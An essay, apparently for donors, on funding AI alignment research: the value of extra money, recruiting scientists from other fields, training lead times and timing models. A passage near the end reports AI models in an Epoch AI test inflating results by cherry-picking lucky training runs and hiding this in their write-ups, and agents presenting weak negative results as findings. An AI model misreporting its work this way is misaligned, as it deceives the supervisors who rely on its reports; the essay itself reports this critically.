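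The total also depends on Anthropic's share price. A one-dollar change moves the $144 billion by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all the AI safety giving on Manifund's list for 2026. TNW, a technology news site, points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with those companies' valuations. If organisations hire based on these pledges and the share price collapses, their junior staff could end up like the NIH's postdocs. Multi-year grants paid in cash would protect them somewhat.

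### What an extra dollar is worth

An extra dollar probably buys less research than it did a year ago. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the research an extra dollar buys is proportional to (research spending)^(−0.7). If spending has risen from $570 million to $1.85 billion, an extra dollar now buys about 44% as much as it did in 2025. The true fall is probably smaller, because many of the new grants will pay for several years of work and the growing field has found more good projects to fund.

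Suppose a tenth of the $144 billion goes to AI safety and donors spend 10% of that tenth each year. Yearly funding would rise by another $1.4 billion, or 78%, and the value of an extra dollar would fall by a further third. If all the new money went into wages and the supply of researchers were as inelastic as in the earlier example, the number of researchers would grow by only 12%. Our donor therefore has a good reason to give now, before the new money arrives, especially to groups that need time to prepare for it.

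The average also hides large differences between projects. Grantmaking.ai, a funding round that Manifund hosted in 2026, had $1 million to give. It received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 projects that they thought worth funding got nothing from that round. Another $1 million might have paid for most of them, whereas it would add less than 3% to one year of Redwood's budget.

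## Recruiting experienced people from other fields

A donor who doubts that a newcomer will be ready in time can look for people who already choose research problems and supervise others in another field. They would still have to learn about alignment, and how difficult this is depends on how far their field is from it. The best evidence comes from large studies of scientists who changed fields, though none is specifically about alignment research.

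### What carries over

Suppose the laboratory with the unreliable grader hires a physicist who has run a group of ten. Physicists spend much of their time checking whether a signal comes from nature or from the apparatus, so the recruit would probably suspect early on that the persuasive wrong answers share a telltale feature. A security engineer would try to fool the grader, and a mathematician might work out what would have to be true for its marks to be reliable. Management experience should carry over too, because knowing when to stop a failing project or how to tell a junior colleague that an idea won't work depends little on the field.

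How much useful engineering skill recruits bring depends on their field. A senior software engineer can be useful almost immediately, and AI companies told MATS that they need such people to put safety research into products. Physicists and mathematicians can often program, but few have trained a large model or kept a long computation running across hundreds of chips.

Research taste is probably the hardest part of seniority to transfer between fields, because it depends on knowing which experiments take little time and compute, which results tend not to hold for the next model, and which ideas other groups dropped and why. Experience can even hinder a recruit. A physicist who has learned to look for simple laws may keep looking for them where there are none, while a new graduate at least knows how much there is to learn. Recruits from other fields also lack references from people alignment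 employers trust.

These difficulties are much smaller for a machine-learning researcher, who is changing topics within the same field. Someone who has spent ten years making image classifiers harder to fool already uses the same tools as alignment researchers, reads many of the same papers and may know some of the people. They mostly lack a sense of which results matter for safety. How much a security engineer has to learn depends on the job. Stopping an AI agent from tampering with its own monitoring is close to ordinary security work, but finding out why training produced an agent that tries to do so is a new subject.

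Experienced recruits can produce results quickly when somebody finds them a problem that fits their skills. In June 2022 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. By November he had described a way to hide a statistical watermark in a model's text, and an OpenAI engineer had built a prototype. The method uses pseudorandom functions, a standard cryptographic tool that Aaronson already knew well. However, solving one well-chosen problem takes less knowledge of a field than judging which of its problems are worth solving.

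### The pivot penalty

The pivot penalty is the measured fall in the impact of a scientist's work as it moves further from their earlier work. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues gave it that name in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They analysed 25.8 million papers and measured how far each one was from its author's previous research by comparing the journals it cited with the journals the author had cited before. If a lists the share of earlier citations that went to each journal, and b does the same for the new paper, then

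distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The distance is 0 if the new paper cites the same mix of journals as the researcher's past papers, and 1 if there is no overlap. If half of a physicist's past citations went to journal A and half to journal B, and the new paper splits its citations equally between B and C, the distance is 0.5. A first alignment paper that cited neither A nor B would score 1.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers in which scientists moved the least, 7.4% reached that level, compared with 2.2% of those in which they moved the most.

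Part of this gap reflects differences between scientists who change fields and those who don't. Scientists whose work is going badly may be more inclined to move, and they would have written fewer high-impact papers in any field. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. The penalty was slightly steeper later in a career, which is bad news for recruiting established scientists. It also appeared in work by teams, so having a co-author doesn't remove it, and it has grown over the past five decades.

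The COVID-19 pandemic is the study's closest parallel to the donor's situation, because it suddenly gave scientists from many fields an urgent reason to work on one problem. Those who wrote about COVID-19 moved unusually far from their earlier research. Papers on the disease were generally cited a lot, but those by the scientists who had moved furthest did worse than the others. Urgency and a large audience raised the impact of the whole subject, but they didn't make outsiders as good at it as insiders.

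The donor should be careful about using the 7.4% and 2.2% figures as a forecast. The study compares people who move with people who stay, but alignment gains nothing from a physicist who stays in physics. A recruit who is only half as productive as before may still be an excellent researcher by alignment's standards. The study also doesn't show how long recruits take to become productive. It measures each paper against the author's earlier work, so a physicist's fifth alignment paper counts as a much shorter move than the first. The penalty is best read as an initial loss of unknown duration.

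### Starting over before a career begins

If the penalty comes from expertise, reputation and contacts built up in the old field, people who switch before they have built up much should suffer less. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

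Changing subject put these applicants at a small disadvantage. After allowing for grades and other characteristics, the average switch lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about as much as a 0.06 drop in undergraduate grade average. Students who had switched graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. If that rate were constant, they would take about 12% longer, or seven extra months on a five-year degree. But graduations cluster around certain years, so the typical delay for those who finish is probably shorter. Their publications and citations were about the same as other students'.

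The last result suggests that little of the penalty remains after several years of proper training in the new field. It isn't conclusive, because the university admitted only the switchers it thought most promising, and a student with one degree has less to unlearn than a professor. Still, it makes a permanent loss of productivity look unlikely for recruits who study the subject seriously.

Xiang and colleagues also found tentative evidence that having a referee who has published in the target field helps. Applicants with such a referee faced an admission penalty about three quarters smaller, though the difference was statistically significant only on the two alternative measures of distance, not on the main one. Alignment employers have the same worry as admissions committees, and a short joint project with a known alignment researcher would give an experienced recruit somebody to vouch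 for them.

### What citations miss

Citations are a poor guide to usefulness in a field as young as alignment research. A result that changes how one AI company trains its models might do more good than a hundred cited papers, even if none of them cite it. The field is also small, so few people can cite a given paper, and a handful of groups can raise each other's citation counts. Much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts, which journal-based measures handle badly.

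Some of the penalty may reflect a loss of reputation rather than worse work. Scientists tend to cite people they know, and few people in a new field know a newcomer. This should matter less to a donor who wants a problem solved than to the scientist's head of department, but it still matters to the donor because a good result can't help if nobody reads it. Citations could also make switchers look better than they are, because a famous physicist's first paper on AI will get attention whether or not it is right.

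*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises an anonymous public review of the study, commissioned by The Unjournal. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the finding but thought that Hill and colleagues should have explored the benefits of pivoting further. The evaluator also raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish. For instance, if people take longer to recognise work that comes from outside their field, counting citations too early would exaggerate the penalty. The evaluator also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

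None of these objections eliminates the penalty, and one would expect a penalty when people do something new. But they are reasons to treat the 70% fall in high-impact papers, implied by the 7.4% and 2.2% figures, as an upper limit on the early loss rather than an estimate of it.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Even if recruits would do well, the donor still has to persuade them to move. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money that takes. The US National Institutes of Health lets scientists propose whatever they like in open competitions, but also sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers looked at which scientists applied for the chosen topics and how similar each topic was to their past publications.

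According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), offering more money attracted more applicants, but the similarity between a topic and a scientist's work mattered far more. Across 20 million pairings of a scientist with a topic, the average chance of applying was about one in 1,800. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

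Myers estimated that expected funding has to be four times as large to make a scientist indifferent to moving one standard deviation away from their previous work. One standard deviation is a short distance. In an example from the online appendix, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys would need the fourfold increase to work next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead of one against dengue, even though both projects use the same kind of monkey.

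Moving from virology or physics to alignment is a much bigger change than the moves behind the fourfold figure, so the figure shouldn't be extrapolated that far. In some ways, it probably overstates the difficulty. Health officials told Myers that they use targeted money to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have avoided those topics because they are dull. A biologist may also need new equipment costing over $100,000, whereas an alignment researcher mostly needs computing time, which a funder can rent.

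More importantly, Myers's price is for a typical scientist, and the donor doesn't need typical ones. If only one physicist in a thousand already worries about AI and would move for an ordinary salary, a donor who finds that person pays far less than four times the usual amount. Myers's figures are therefore strong evidence against offering large grants to uninterested people, but weak evidence against searching for interested ones. The published article also found that the higher productivity of scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the extra cost.

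### Whether people stay

The targeted grants Myers studied changed what scientists published, but the effect had faded four to five years after the award. Emil Bargmann Madsen and Mathias Wullum Nielsen found something similar among about 10,000 grant holders in British physics, engineering and bioscience. Scientists with grants for a set theme changed their interests slightly more than comparable scientists with open grants, and both groups drifted back towards their old interests when the grants ended.

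A study of Swiss and Norwegian grants by the Research on Research Institute in London also concluded that targeted calls do not change what scientists study in the longer term, according to the news site Science|Business (*Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape…*). In *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, Brady, Traag and colleagues probably describe an earlier stage of the same project, with over 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 others. They initially found that the topics of targeted grants closely matched what the holders published, but that would also happen if people mostly applied for money for work they were already doing.

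The most encouraging evidence comes from clean energy. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared American scientists who won energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. The winners' later work moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a government agency that funds risky energy technology and deliberately looks for people new to the subject, and smaller for general calls for proposals. Funders can apparently attract outsiders if they try to, at least for a time.

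Losing recruits matters more if transformative AI is further away. Suppose a machine-learning researcher takes one year to become a senior alignment researcher and returns to other work four years later. If the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant and the median arrival time is three years, leaving reduces the expected productive years from 3.4 to 2.1. With a twelve-year median, it reduces them from 16.3 to 3.4. For a physicist who needs three years to become senior and also leaves five years after starting, the expected productive years fall from 2.2 to 0.8 with a three-year median and from 14.6 to 1.6 with a twelve-year median. A temporary grant therefore makes more sense when transformative AI is near and the recruit comes from a closely related field. If transformative AI is a decade or more away, a donor would do better to fund a permanent post, or at least find out whether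 anyone else will.

The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests that funders who want to change research directions will probably have to do more than target grants at a problem, and that flexible capacity-building grants may let researchers follow a promising new direction. Besides funding, a professor who moves into alignment might also need colleagues who understand the work and a department that counts it towards promotion.

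### Physicists and wartime radar

Recruiting physicists for radar research in the Second World War went much better than the modern evidence would suggest. In September 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a small device that produced microwaves strong enough for a radar set that could fit inside an aircraft. Within weeks the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was setting up the Radiation Laboratory to use it. Its director, Lee DuBridge, and many of the first recruits were nuclear physicists.

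The first staff of the MIT Radiation Laboratory had done almost no radar work before, but in early January 1941 they had a set on the roof that picked up echoes from buildings across the Charles River, and by March they were testing one in an aircraft. They therefore needed a few months at most to become productive in the field. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and designed about half of the radar used in the war.

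The change of field was smaller than it looks, however, because nuclear physicists had been building cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles with powerful radio-frequency fields, and were used to making unreliable electronics work. Machine-learning researchers and security engineers likewise bring directly useful skills to alignment. Most pure mathematicians don't, unless someone finds them a problem in their own field, as OpenAI did for Aaronson.

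The physicists also started with the hard part done, because the magnetron already worked and they only had to build things around it. If Christiano is right to doubt that any current approach to alignment will be enough, the field has useful methods but no equivalent of the magnetron. Someone still has to find the idea that everyone else can develop, and an outsider's general ability to build things is less of a substitute for knowing the field in that search.

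Radar researchers could also tell quickly and reliably whether their work had succeeded, because a set either picked up the aircraft or it didn't. Some alignment work can be tested in the same way. The laboratory can plant persuasive wrong answers and count how many its grader misses, and a physicist could be productive on such a project within months. But no test today can settle whether a much more capable model will behave well when it could get away with behaving badly. A recruit with poor judgement can work on questions like that for years without discovering that their judgement is poor.

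The war also made recruiting easier. Universities released their staff, whole circles of colleagues moved together, and hardly any employer could offer work that seemed more important. Alignment has money and, for some people, a similar sense of urgency. However, AI companies compete for the same scientists to make models more capable, and most academics see no emergency that would justify leaving their subject. This condition may change the most quickly. If governments believed the shortest forecasts, they could make it much easier for scientists to move, though by then there might be little time left for them to learn the field.

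The radar effort shows that experienced people can contribute within months when they join a concentrated effort on a well-defined problem close to their skills. COVID-19 research was also urgent, but scientists mostly chose their own projects, and many chose ones far from their expertise. The lesson for donors is probably to pay someone who knows alignment well to divide part of it into problems that outsiders can start on, before funding the outsiders.

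### Current programmes

The UK AI Security Institute is trying something like this with its Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It published a list of open problems sorted by discipline, including complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, so that specialists could see where their knowledge might apply. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing time.

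By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute announced awards to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most about £450,000 each. Most of the researchers can stay at their own universities, which makes it easier to accept an award but also easier to return to their old subject afterwards. The oldest projects have run for less than a year, so it is too early to know how many will produce something useful, let alone how many of the researchers will stay in alignment.

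Anthropic's Fellows Program is closer to a career change. Anthropic announced it in December 2024, mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety research, although others could apply. Fellows in the first cohort worked full-time for six months with a mentor from the company. They received $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs, or roughly $115,000 each, excluding the mentors' time. Our donor's million would pay for eight places.

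Anthropic later reported that about 80% of the first cohort had written a paper and about 40% had joined the company full-time. These are good results for six months. But the cohort was small and carefully selected, some fellows already had experience in machine learning, and writing a paper with an expert mentor doesn't show that someone can lead the next one. Because Anthropic runs the programme, its own hiring is also weak evidence of whether the rest of the field gains senior people.

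MATS's Residency and Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute for mathematicians have the same aim, and both are too new to have results. None of these programmes has published how long its experienced entrants take to choose their own problems and supervise others. A programme could easily find out by asking each entrant's mentor once a year how much guidance the person still needs. Within three years, the donor would have better evidence on lead times than anything in this section.

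### Lead time and loss of productivity

For now, a donor has to rely on judgement. A machine-learning researcher who already leads projects probably needs six months to two years to become a senior alignment researcher, and one year is a reasonable middle figure. Someone fresh from a doctorate needs longer because they also have to learn to supervise. A senior security engineer might need one to four years, with less time needed if the work stays close to security. For an established physicist or mathematician, two to five years still seems right, with a middle figure of three. The radar case suggests that some will be faster, but only on problems that someone else has chosen for them.

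The loss of productivity after that point is even less certain. For the physicist, an initial loss of 50% lies between the 70% fall in high-impact papers, which is probably too pessimistic, and the lack of any visible loss among doctoral students who switched early. The loss could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A machine-learning researcher's background is much closer to alignment, so 10–30% is more plausible. The loss should shrink as the recruit learns, and the calculation below assumes that it halves every three years.

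If the initial loss is λ and it halves every h years, the share of a recruit's expected output that it removes is

λ × h / (M + h),

where M is again the median wait. With a three-year median, the physicist's 50% initial loss removes 25% of the total, because there may be no time to recover from it. With a twelve-year median, it removes only 10%. The table combines this with the chance of finishing in time, leaving out retirement and anything recruits produce before they are senior. It gives the result in years of work by someone who had been in the field all along.

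| Recruit | Lead time | Initial loss | Median 3 years | Median 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior machine-learning researcher | 1 year (0.5–2) | 20% (10–30%) | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| Senior security engineer | 2 years (1–4) | 30% (10–50%) | 2.3 | 14.5 |
| Established physicist or mathematician | 3 years (2–5) | 50% (30–70%) | 1.6 | 13.1 |

With a three-year median, the machine-learning researcher is worth almost twice as much as the physicist, who is worth barely more than a newcomer with a five-year lead time. The physicist's figure runs from 0.9 at the pessimistic end of both ranges to 2.3 at the optimistic end. The machine-learning researcher's runs from 2.3 to 3.7, so even a slow machine-learning researcher should do about as well as a fast physicist. With a twelve-year median, the recruit's field matters much less than whether they are unusually good and intend to stay.

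## Whether AI tools shorten training or replace trainees

The lead times given so far come from people who learned research before AI agents could write and run most of an experiment. Newcomers who start now will train alongside such agents, which could change their value to the donor in three ways. They may run more experiments and learn faster, or they may learn less because agents do the routine work that newcomers used to practise on. AI may also match senior researchers' judgement before it transforms the rest of the world, in which case training would stop being worthwhile before the date forecast for transformative AI.

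### How much faster people could learn

Acquiring research taste is slow partly because trainees have to wait to find out whether an idea was any good. If testing an idea takes six months, as Gleave and colleagues think it may, a trainee working alone can test ten ideas in five years. If AI agents cut each test to two months, the trainee can test thirty, giving them more chances to compare predictions with results.

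AI tools won't speed up all parts of training equally. Suppose half of a four-year lead time is spent writing code and running experiments, and the other half reading, choosing questions, talking to mentors and learning to supervise. Doubling the speed of coding and experiments would cut the lead time to three years. Even if they took no time at all, the lead time would still be two years, so tools can't cut it by more than half unless they also speed up the other work.

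AI probably helps with the reading. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, and a random share of them could use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rule-breaking may explain about a fifth of the immediate gain. However, the average gain across 14 other studies was also positive.

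The immediate gain was about a quarter of what the other students learned from the session. If AI added a quarter to everything a trainee learned, a four-year lead time would fall to 3.2 years. This extrapolation is generous, because remembering facts about gene editing is very different from knowing which experiment to run.

### What people don't learn when AI does the work

A few of the students had AI write their essays. They handed in much better essays than the students without AI, but when they wrote unaided a week later, they had no advantage.

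*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested something closer to a new alignment researcher's work. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

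How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four participants who let it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions finished in 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Shen and Tamkin expect modern agents to reduce learning further, because they remove even the effort of composing a question.

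*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial that supports the same conclusion, in which Bastani and colleagues tested chatbot help with mathematics on about a thousand secondary-school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

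Fellowship mentors could ask fellows to write down the result they expect before an agent runs an experiment, and to look for a bug themselves before asking the agent to find it. This would slow down the current project, so a mentor who mainly wants results may not insist on it.

AI also makes it harder to tell who has learned. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants, some of whom got ChatGPT and training in using it for data science. Those who did performed better on the tasks, but showed no sign of knowing more when they later answered technical questions without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people likewise did worse alone afterwards than they had with AI. Employers already find a three-month fellowship project too short to show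 whether someone can work independently, and a project done with AI agents shows even less.

### Whether juniors or seniors gain more

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, some of whom were randomly assigned an AI drafting assistant. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean account of the trial, gives separate results for juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience). With the assistant, drafts were 0.38 standard deviations better after 90 days, and juniors improved the most. All the lawyers then reviewed a patent without AI. Seniors who had been given the assistant did 0.45 standard deviations better than other seniors. Juniors who had been given it did no better on average than other juniors, though their scores were more spread out.

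One explanation is that people learn from AI when they already know enough to challenge its answers. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence". But only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them from the group without AI. A simple comparison of groups that small has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so AI may have helped the juniors as much as the seniors, or set them back. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that only 91 lawyers completed the trial.

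Experience also seems to help people get more out of agents. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice ended in verified success about 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediate and expert users. Most of the difference is between novices and everyone else, which suggests that moderate skill is enough to get much of the benefit. But the comparison may mislead because experts and novices bring different tasks. Employers told MATS that senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

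An older trial found the opposite. When 758 consultants used GPT-4, the weaker ones improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%. But they were using a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, whereas an agent carries out long tasks and someone has to notice when it goes wrong.

This gives the donor a slight reason to favour recruiting from other fields. An established physicist may lack machine-learning engineering skills, but agents can do that work, and the physicist has years of practice at doubting results. A newcomer lacks both the skills and the practice. The patent trial supports this only loosely, since its senior participants were experts in the field they were working in.

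### The work newcomers practise on

Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments that give juniors and seniors the same task ignore how their jobs differ. Juniors normally do work such as cleaning data or drafting memos, and AI can do more of that work than of seniors' work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) adds that firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI handles the routine work that used to train experts, so today's gains may not last once the people who learned without AI leave.

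In economics, the decline in the use of research assistants has been small so far. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers issued since 2018. The share that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. Outside one small series on methods, the fall wasn't concentrated where authors disclosed using AI, so something else may explain it. Papers also appear long after the research begins, so the newest agents may not have affected these figures yet.

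Alignment could change faster, because most of its experiments are software. MATS's interviewees expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. In the earlier payback model with a three-year median, supervision was worthwhile only if it raised the juniors' output while they learned. If an AI agent would have run the same experiments anyway, that extra output disappears, and supervision returns about half the senior time it takes. The donor can no longer assume that trainees' experiments will make up for the time spent supervising them.

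### Whether AI can match senior judgement

The best recent tests suggest that AI agents can do a junior researcher's engineering but not yet a senior researcher's job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

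The agents completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

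In the laboratory with the unreliable grader, such an agent could write the persuasive wrong answers and run the test in an afternoon. But it might try only twenty easy examples, find no flaw and report that the grader is sound, so someone would have to know that twenty were too few.

The evidence covers only two papers. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them.

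*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a numerical target. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one invented by humans, unknown to either model, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, or 35% on a generous reading. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

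Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. A supervisor who relied on the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded. As long as agents do this, people who can catch it become more valuable. Catching it takes the debugging skill that Shen and Tamkin's participants failed to learn when AI did the work.

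Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating that method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that agents still have difficulty both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out.

AI companies report more impressive results from their own use of AI. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt, and that Anthropic attributes only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions to humans. These accounts are compatible with the tests, because a company can leave thousands of small decisions to AI while its staff make the few that determine whether a project is worth doing.

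The failures are also weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in two years. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if development goes at full speed. If they are right, AI will overtake senior researchers before most people who start training now have finished.

### The effect on productive years

Suppose AI makes human researchers redundant D years before transformative AI arrives. A trainee with a lead time of L years then gets useful work only if transformative AI takes longer than L + D years, and the formula for productive years becomes

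2^(−(L + D)/M) × M/ln 2.

The table applies it to a trainee with a four-year lead time.

| Case | Median 3 years | Median 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.7 | 13.7 |
| Tools cut the lead time to two years | 2.7 | 15.4 |
| Trainees stop being useful two years earlier | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| Both | 1.7 | 13.7 |

Halving the lead time raises productive years by 59% if the median timeline to transformative AI is three years, and by 12% if it is twelve. If trainees also stop being useful two years earlier, the gain disappears. It therefore matters to the donor whether AI tools shorten training by more than they bring forward the end of useful human research.

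The formula overstates how much useful work trainees can expect when the median is short. With a three-year median and a two-year gap, it implies a 37% chance that AI has already overtaken senior researchers, which the tests contradict. If the donor rules that out but keeps the median and the gap, the median date when human research stops being useful is one year away. Assuming a constant yearly chance, someone with a four-year lead time can then expect about one month of useful work, and someone with a two-year lead time about four months. A recruit who needs one year is worth eight times as much as a newcomer who needs four, rather than twice as much under the original formula. With a twelve-year median, the same correction gives 10.9 years of useful work for a four-year lead time and 12.6 for a two-year lead time.

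The two-year gap may be too long for the shortest forecasts, in which AI surpasses experts at almost everything within about a year of automating research. People may also remain useful during the gap by checking research that nobody yet trusts AI to check. If they kept half their value until transformative AI arrived, the one month would increase to nearly three months, and the four months to nearly eleven.

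## How plans should weigh early and late arrival

Most of the calculations so far treat a year of research as equally useful whenever transformative AI arrives. They count a long lead time as a drawback only because it might end too late. But researchers may be able to do far more good if AI arrives at one date than at another, so a donor who looks only at probabilities could prepare for the wrong date.

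Leverage is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that time is. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, and a donor is choosing between two grants. One would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, but only if AI came early. The other would cut it by one point, but only if AI came late. The first grant cuts the risk by 1 point on average and the second by 0.8, so the donor should choose the first even though early arrival is less likely.

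### What to do first when decades remain

In 2014 Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, about when to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential). His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to safe AI may then learn that a different problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem they worked on anyway. In 2014, for example, nobody could have checked whether a grader gives high marks to a chatbot's persuasive wrong answers, because no such chatbot existed.

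There are other reasons to start early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. People who improve their skills early have longer to use them. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an hour spent building the movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the most interested people had joined. Some work also has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure of this point, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

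He concluded that people should concentrate on direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and leave most research on specific dangers for later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, wins academic respect for the subject or keeps supporters interested. He thought specific research done straight away could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

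If Ord was right, training newcomers was an excellent use of money in 2014, because it improves skills, enlarges the field and has to happen in sequence. But his advice assumed something like 25 to 35 years before most of the risk, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Twelve of those years have passed. Even if transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's current median, our donor is already halfway there from the 2014 essay, and researchers can now study systems that resemble the ones they worry about. The reasoning that favoured training in 2014 therefore supports doing much more direct work today.

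It is hard to say whether the movement followed Ord's advice closely enough. The Effective Altruism Forum asked its readers this question in 2026, and two of the replies were critical but offered no data. One said the movement had repeatedly drawn talent and money away from good sources of growth. The other said that people who expect transformative AI to arrive soon dominate the discussion more than their arguments justify.

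### Two models from 2015

Ord's essay doesn't show how to add up these considerations. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposed two simple models for doing so, with estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The paper defined "soon" as roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years, and "later" as it arriving in 20 to 70 years.

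The first model compares the direct value of a little extra research on each case:

value of work for soon / value of work for later = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

The second model, which allows for growth, is shorter:

value of work for soon / value of work for later = (p_S / p_L) × (h_L / h_S).

| Factor | What it compares | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_S / p_L | The chance of early arrival with the chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
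| n_S / n_L | How relevant today's work would be in the early case and in the late case | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| r_L / r_S | All the work people will have done by the time AI arrives, in the late case and in the early case | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| h_L / h_S | The work people had already done for the late case and for the early case | 3 | 1–10 |

The direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work for late arrival, even though early arrival is much less likely. Nearly all of this comes from the factor of ten, which depends on diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody has much idea how hard the problem is, in which case each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. Doubling the total takes ten more researcher-years in a field that has done ten, but a hundred more in a field that has done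 a hundred, so one extra year is worth ten times as much in the smaller field.

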